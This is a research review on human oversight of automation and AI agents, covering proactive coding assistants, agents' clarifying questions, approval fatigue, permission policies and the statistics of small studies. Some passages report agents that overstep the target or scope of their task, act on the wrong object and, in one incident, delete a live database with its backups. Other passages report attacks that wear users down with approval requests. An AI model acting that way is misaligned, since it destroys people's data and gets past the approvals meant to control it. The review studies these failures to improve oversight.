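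*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a trial of waiting and proactive versions of an AI agent, all using the same language model and basic instructions. Eighteen computer science students wrote three small Python programs, with up to 30 minutes for each. One proactive version changed code and sent messages without showing what it was doing. Another had a visible cursor and a label showing its current activity.

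| Average | Waited for a request | Proactive, activity hidden | Proactive, activity visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

Students completed 50 of the 54 tasks. Some felt more efficient with the proactive assistants, but completion times did not differ significantly between versions. Students did take in each response faster with the proactive assistants, which the researchers attribute to well-timed help. The unrequested messages may also have been shorter or less important, since many only acknowledged that the student had finished a block of code. The loss of awareness is the same problem that adaptive automation causes in a cockpit. Making the assistant's activity visible may have reduced it,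 but the two proactive versions did not differ significantly.

The assistants intervened 398 times without a request. Students used 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Students who stopped typing for 30 seconds were often thinking hard, though the designers had assumed they had attention to spare. Interventions worked better after students had run the program or pasted in several lines, much as the polite adviser in the engine-fault experiment did better by letting people finish a check.

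Both trials used versions of GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Better suggestions would make unrequested help more useful, but they could still interrupt a programmer who has stopped typing to think.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent that does the whole job must also recognise when its instructions are incomplete. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents software problems with missing information and found that asking the user improved performance by up to 74% over working without interaction. It therefore matters how often agents ask when nobody tells them what is missing.

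Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, which people had created by hiding information, making it ambiguous or introducing contradictions. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database didn't define "quick". The agent could question a simulated human, who answered only questions about these gaps. The table gives the results for the database tasks, counting a task as passed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

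| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

Every model passed less than 10% of the software tasks when it had to ask. Pass rates are a harsh measure here because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it would notice all four in only 41% of attempts.

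An agent could also find every gap by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that address a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps scores 14.5% if only 8% of its questions are relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the database tasks, 57.5%. The score treats every irrelevant question as equally bad, although a question causes much more trouble when the user is absent or absorbed in other work.

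Guessing can do more harm when an agent controls live systems. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly each instruction identified the action and its target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. They tested five combinations of model and agent software, using three models, most of them small, and switched off requests for approval.

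When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest target, only 9% were, and in 75% the agent acted on the wrong object. Depending on the combination, the agent overstepped the intended target or scope in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs.

The agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would do more harm, although Horvitz's rule requires more caution in such cases. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared or live systems. The software around the model also affected how often it asked questions. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 32% of runs with OpenAI's own agent software and in 11% with another program, possibly because only OpenAI's software offered a ready-made way to ask.

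Newer models ask good questions when told to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, gave nine models 100 jobs modelled on real freelance software projects. Each agent questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 87.5% on a test of what the client wanted and working software for 67 of the 100 jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and completed 63 jobs.

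The researchers directly measured how much the questions helped two of the weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 jobs without contact with the client, 49 after asking questions and 75 when it received all the requirements at the start. Because the agents had explicit instructions to clarify the requirements, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed the gaps unprompted. HiL-Bench tests that, but on older models, so its low scores may not apply to current ones.

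Training can improve the decision to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a method that led an agent to ask questions about 86% of vague instructions, and to judge correctly whether a question was necessary in 84% of all cases. Those instructions were vague from the start, whereas many of the gaps in HiL-Bench appear only after the agent has started work.

### What usage records show

Experiments use simulated or recruited users, but companies can see how people ordinarily use their products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

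Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. In effect, many experienced users had moved from a consent design to an override design.

Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. But interruptions could also rise without any extra attention, because someone who approves each action individually can refuse a bad one beforehand and has less reason to interrupt. Users interrupt only 9% of turns, and it is impossible to tell from the records whether anyone was watching the other 91%. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning, since those who trusted it less could have stopped using it.

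On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or seek approval (11%). Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32%). Some of those interruptions may have happened because the agent didn't ask a question it should have.

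Anthropic produced these figures about its own product. They are observational, since users chose their own settings and tasks. Claude classified how complex each task was and why the work stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The records cover late 2025 and early 2026 and come overwhelmingly from software work, where people can test the results more easily than in law or medicine.

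### When approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting requests without examining them. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), older research on computer security had already found that few people read or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. The paper argues that agents add another difficulty, because the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside the request.

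*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine even though the script can contain any code. The paper analyzes 290 reports about how agents handled files, and links 80 to automatic approval and 31 to requests that didn't tell users enough. Some users had switched approvals off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session. These reports don't show how common the problems are, since people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

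Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, which Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from software practitioners, who described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Their approvals were therefore a poor measure of trust, and a system that learned from them to ask less often could be responding to users' tiredness.

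Attackers could also exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with requests, or to win approval with harmless-looking summaries.

### Asking only about risky actions

An obvious remedy is to ask only about actions that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks some dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The system sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly made such distinctions, so the surrounding software has to make them.

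People don't necessarily review an agent's requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote rules in advance for what an agent should always do, never do or ask about. Under these rules, people saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the agent's task, but they approved more of them. The rules blocked significantly less overreach than a standard design with a human in the loop. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133.

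Selection may explain part of this, since anyone who wrote "never" for a kind of action saw no requests for it, and the requests went only to people already willing to consider it. Still, many people used "ask" to put off a decision. Every action involving private data in the experiment was overreach, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for such actions and only 10 chose "never".

Software can also check an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" in Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, considers it better than constant approval requests but notes that it would still have let the action through in 11% of cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the same actions a tired user would have stopped.

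### Agreeing on a plan and checking progress

A user can also settle the important choices before the agent starts. Cocoa, a system for research tasks, lets the user and the agent plan together and then share the work. Magentic-UI lets users reject a plan or approve particular steps. By agreeing on a plan, the user can make one decision while she is still paying attention instead of many small approvals.

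The timing of questions matters for the same reason. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent had completed 10% of a long task. Clarifying the inputs remained useful until about halfway. After that, any clarification led to worse results than never asking.

A plan can't cover what nobody has discovered yet. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent should therefore ask about the goal at the start, explore before committing to a plan, and still be able to ask later.

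Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should pause so that the user can check its progress. A simplified version of the problem, with illustrative numbers, shows the trade-off. Suppose each step takes *t* seconds and goes wrong with probability *e*, and a check takes *c* seconds. If the user checks every *k* steps, an error will on average spoil about half of the stretch since the last check. The checks and repairs then add roughly

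*c* / *k* + *e* × *k* × *t* / 2

seconds per step, which is lowest when *k* = √(2*c* / (*e* × *t*)). With 20-second steps, a 2% error rate and 10-second checks, the user should check about every seven steps. This adds around 3 seconds per step, compared with about 6 for a single check after 30 steps and 10 for a check after every step.

In one experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks at calculated moments during the task reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred checking during the task. The comparison supports checking during the task but doesn't show that the calculated moments were better than another regular schedule.

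### Actions that can be undone

These calculations assume that the user can undo a mistake. If she can't, the check has to come before the action, even if the agent is rarely wrong. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent was reportedly working on a test system at the software company PocketOS when it deleted the live database and its backups. The loss disrupted work at the car-rental businesses that used the company's software.

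Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its records from outside customers' agents appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. This suggests that a system could ask about every irreversible action without asking very often, provided it can recognise them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. When the user is absent, an agent could go further and work on a copy of her files until she returns. She could then inspect and test the finished result before approving it, instead of approving a command whose effects she has to guess. This wouldn't work for an email or a non-refundable flight, so the agent would have to prepare those and wait.

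## Sample sizes, confounded designs and pooled results

Most direct comparisons of adaptive and adaptable automation had only a few dozen participants, because each person takes hours to train and test. Sauer, Kao and Wastell, for example, divided 36 people among three schemes, and groups of 12 can reliably reveal only very large differences.

### What small groups can detect

Researchers usually express a difference as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. They also choose a significance level, normally 5%, and a power, which is the probability of a significant result if a difference of that size exists. For two separate groups and 80% power, each group needs roughly

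*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect half a standard deviation, each group needs 15.7 / 0.25, or about 63 people, and a small correction raises this to 64. With only 12 people per group, *d* has to be about 1.2.

Bailey and colleagues' results imply that workload ratings have a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that much variation, an experiment with 12 people per group can reliably detect a difference of 18 points, and one with 64 per group can reliably detect a difference of 7 or 8. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, an experiment with 12 people per group would detect it only about one time in five.

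When a small experiment finds a significant difference, the true difference is probably smaller. Bailey and colleagues had 18 people per group, so a difference in workload had to reach about 10 points to be significant. The 13-point difference they found for having control of the automation could therefore easily be an overestimate.

Testing the same people under both schemes is much more efficient, because stable differences between people cancel out. The formula becomes

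*n* = 7.85 / *d*²

where *d* is now the average difference between a person's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. With 24 people, as in Melman's driving experiment, the smallest *d* that gives 80% power is about 0.6.

The size of that difference in ordinary standard deviations depends on how closely people's two scores correlate. It is still 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5 but falls to 0.38 at a correlation of 0.8, which separate groups could detect only with about 110 people each. The Army experiment on voluntary and forced handoffs shows the benefit. Its confidence interval for workload was about 6 points wide with 24 pilots, compared with 23 points for the 36 students in the first experiment by Bailey and colleagues.

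The disadvantage is that one scheme can affect how a person behaves under the next. Someone who has spent an hour deciding when to switch on the automation may keep checking her performance after the system takes over that decision. Varying the order spreads this effect across the schemes but doesn't remove it.

Tatasciore and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 73 people for 95% power to detect *d* = 0.43. But they took that effect size from their earlier experiments on brief and fuller explanations. Letting people choose between explanations could have a much smaller effect, and 73 people might then be too few to detect it.

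### No significant difference does not mean equal

If two groups of 12 had exactly the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend 0.85 standard deviations in each direction, so either scheme could be considerably better. To show that two schemes are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, and then show that the true difference lies within that margin. For a margin of half a standard deviation, this takes about 70 people per group.

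A related mistake is to infer that two conditions differ because one had a significant effect and the other didn't. In Berretta's gearbox experiment, people reported significantly more flow with the adaptive robot than with the static one, while the adaptable robot did not differ significantly from the static one. The direct comparison between the adaptive and adaptable robots was not significant, so these results don't establish that adaptive automation did better. With groups of 6 and 11, the difference would have had to be about 1.5 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting it.

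### Differences besides who starts the shift

More participants would make these estimates more precise but would not remove confounds, which are other differences between the schemes that could explain the result. Each experiment tests a particular trigger against particular operators with particular controls. If a slow trigger does worse than well-trained operators, as may have happened in Sauer's experiment, the result is weak evidence about a faster trigger. Researchers could check whether the trigger was slow by timing its responses as well as the operators'.

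The side that starts the change of control may also have more information. A fair adaptable scheme would, for example, show the operator the workload projection that the software used in the Army experiment. Melman's experiment did something similar by showing drivers arrows, which makes it one of the better tests of who should make the change.

Total time in automation is harder to equalise, because people given a choice will use different amounts. Montgomery's students had nearly three times as much help when the computer took over the gauges and they decided when to take them back as when they made both changes themselves. Any difference in performance between those schemes combines the effect of who starts the change with the effect of the extra help. If researchers force the amounts to be equal, they remove part of the choice that makes a scheme adaptable.

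Novelty can favour either adaptive or adaptable automation. A robot that slows down by itself may impress people in the first hour but annoy them after a month. Operators may report more effort with unfamiliar buttons than they would after a week of using them.

### Whether any change would help

A change in the level of automation may also make an operator more alert, whatever caused the change. Ruff and Calhoun describe two drone experiments in which people analysed images better when the level followed their performance than when it stayed fixed. In the first, the software took account of five kinds of task, and participants preferred the changing level and felt it reduced their workload. But the number and timing of the changes varied widely, both between people and for the same person, so it was unclear what had helped.

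Ruff and colleagues then compared changes tied to performance with changes timed by a clock, and found no significant difference in performance among 24 participants. The changes themselves may have produced the earlier benefit. Or matching the changes to performance may have helped, while the larger number of changes in that group disrupted people and cancelled the gain. The experiment may also have been too small, since two equal groups would have had only 12 people each. Neither group had a fixed level, so the results cannot show whether clock-based changes are better than none.

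A yoked control group would remove the difference in the number of changes, and a third group with a fixed level would show whether unmatched changes help. At least one experiment with a yoked group has found a benefit from matching the changes to the person. Its adaptive group tracked more accurately and reported less workload than the yoked group. The drone simulator result therefore doesn't settle the question, even for adaptive systems.

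### Students, practice and failures

Most participants in these experiments were students with little practice. If deciding when to shift control is a skill, as Harris and colleagues' results with well-trained participants suggest, short training makes adaptable automation look worse than it would in regular use. But practice can also help people use an adaptive system, because they can learn to anticipate a predictable trigger, so it is hard to say which scheme a short experiment favours.

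Professionals differ from students in what they know and in what they want to keep control of. Rieth's novices and air traffic controllers agreed on autonomy and satisfaction, but that is weak evidence that they would perform alike in an emergency, where a controller's experience matters most.

Many experiments also leave out automation failures. This favours whichever scheme automates the most, because people get its help without having to take over when it stops working. In the Idaho plant simulation, the scheme with the best routine control had the worst results after a fault.

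Failures are difficult to study because only the first one really surprises the operator. If each person provides a single yes-or-no result, researchers need about 90 people per group to distinguish a scheme in which 50% of operators catch the failure from one in which 70% do. Repeating the failure gives more data, but the operators are then expecting it.

### Many outcomes and selective publication

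An experiment that measures workload, trust, awareness and performance in several ways has many chances to produce a false positive. With 20 independent measures and no real differences, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Measures in one experiment are usually correlated, which lowers this probability but does not remove the problem.

In the study of personality on the drone simulator, Ruff and Calhoun found it encouraging that so many results were significant with only 12 participants. But five traits, ten measures and two levels of automation would make 100 tests, and about five of those would be significant by chance. With 12 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.58 to be significant, so every significant correlation looks strong.

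Selective publication makes this worse. Suppose the true difference between two schemes is 0.3 standard deviations and many laboratories test it with 12 people per group. About one in ten will get a significant result. If journals publish only those results, the average published difference will be about 1 standard deviation, more than three times the true one.

Researchers in this field, including Sauer and Ruff, do publish null results on performance, so whole experiments may not often go unpublished. Selective reporting of outcomes within a paper is a more likely problem. Researchers can address it by naming one or two main outcomes before collecting data and reporting all the others as exploratory.

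### What Johnson's pooled results show

Combining small experiments can give a more precise answer than any one of them if they address the same question. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. The effects are in standard deviations, and positive values indicate an advantage for automation that changed during the task.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
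|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but without figures |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

These averages cannot show whether the system or the user should start a change of control. To qualify, a study had to compare changing automation with static automation or manual work, but either the system or the user could start the changes. Adaptive and adaptable automation are therefore on the same side of the comparison.

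The entry criteria also exclude the most relevant evidence, because experiments that compare only adaptive with adaptable automation lack the required static or manual control condition. Sauer's experiment, for example, had two adaptive schemes and one adaptable scheme. Johnson discusses its results anyway and describes the setting as low-stress, although participants worked under noise for part of the time.

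The two kinds of automation could have very different effects on workload and still produce an average of 0.50. Suppose 32 of the 35 studies tested adaptive automation, three tested adaptable automation, and all had equal weight. If adaptive automation lowered workload by 0.6 standard deviations and adaptable automation raised it by 0.5, the average would still be a reduction of about 0.5.

Johnson classified the studies by who had authority and planned to compare the categories, but reports no separate estimates for them. The comparison would probably have been too imprecise, because there were 32 studies of one kind and only three of the other. Judging by the width of the pooled interval, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations. Any difference might also be due to the three studies having used easier tasks or better automation than the 32.

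In Johnson's ranking, triggers that responded to the operator's state gave the largest gains, followed by those that responded to events. Performance-based triggers gave the smallest and least consistent gains. This is consistent with the anxiety and fatigue in Sauer's performance-based group, but Johnson gives no figures for the ranking. The paper also doesn't list the 35 studies or report any measure of how much their results varied, so other researchers cannot check the averages or separate the two kinds of automation themselves.

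Pooling static and manual controls is also a problem because an advantage over manual work may show only that help is better than no help. Johnson's recommendation of mixed-initiative systems with a quick override does not follow from these averages, though it may be good advice. The studies provided almost nothing to pool on loss of skill. None measured long-term retention, and the two that tested manual performance afterwards had mixed results.

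### How few studies test adaptable automation

Reviews consistently find much less research on adaptable than on adaptive automation, although their counts depend on their search terms. Berretta and colleagues attribute a ten-to-one ratio to *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022), but that ratio compares numbers of publications, many of which report no experiment.

In *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) found 14 articles with empirical results. All 14 covered adaptive automation, and six also covered adaptable automation. But the reviewers kept only articles that mentioned "adaptive automation", so they would have missed a study that used only the term "adaptable automation". They also found that researchers define the terms inconsistently. Some call operator-initiated changes "explicit" control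 and treat them as a form of adaptive automation.

Bernabei and Costantino (2024), in *Adaptive Automation: status of research and future challenge*, searched for "adaptable" and "dynamic" as well as "adaptive" automation, but used the label "adaptive automation" for all 181 documents they reviewed. Hauptman, Flathmann and McNeese (2024), in *Adapting to the human*, examined 60 articles on the broader topic of adaptive autonomy. The number of experiments that compare system-initiated with operator-initiated shifts is far smaller than either total.

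With so few comparisons, a review's conclusion can depend on which ones it cites. Bernabei and Costantino cite experiments in which adaptable automation led to less workload, fatigue and anxiety, but adaptable control raised workload in the experiments by Bailey and by Kidwell. Saghafian and colleagues cite both a 2013 study by Sauer and others, in which operators had lower workload and better situation awareness when they controlled the automation, and a 2018 study by Park and others, in which adaptive automation was better for both workload and performance. Saghafian and colleagues suggest that the measures matter, since the 2013 result came from operators' own ratings and the 2018 result also included objective measures.

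### A study that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep the task, the level of automation and the trigger the same, and change only who acts on the trigger's signal. It could use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, with sudden increases in demand at times only the researchers know. After about seven hours of training, each participant would work under five conditions, in varying order.

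| Condition | Who starts the shifts | Does the operator see the trigger's signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | Operator | No |
| Operator with signal | Operator | Yes |
| System | System | Yes |
| Replay of another person's "operator with signal" session | Recorded schedule | No |
| Replay of another person's "system" session | Recorded schedule | No |

The main comparison is between the second and third conditions, where the operator and the system have the same signal. If the system does no better than an operator who sees the signal, but both do better than an operator without it, the benefit of adaptive automation comes mostly from noticing the need for help. If the system does better than an operator who sees the signal, either making the decision is a burden in itself or operators are ignoring good signals.

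The replays account for unequal amounts of automation. Participants have no control in either replay, so any difference between the two must come from the amount and timing of automation in their schedules. Comparing the system condition with its replay would show the effect of matching the shifts to the person.

The experiment would need about 120 participants to detect a within-person difference of 0.3 standard deviations, with a correction for three planned comparisons. Half could have a trigger that is right 95% of the time and half one that is right 70% of the time. Comparing the two groups would test whether operator control becomes more valuable as the trigger gets less accurate, but with 60 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least about half a standard deviation.

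The automation should also fail once without warning in each person's first session. If a third of the participants started with each of the first three conditions, each scheme would have 40 people. That is enough to distinguish a scheme in which half the operators catch the failure from one in which 80% do, but not to detect a smaller difference.

With an hour per condition, the experiment would take about 1,440 hours of participants' time, nearly six times as much as Sauer's. Several laboratories could share the work if they used the same software and fixed their main outcomes in advance. They would then have to repeat the experiment with pilots or controllers, and follow some of them for months, to find out whether the results hold for people who do these jobs every day.
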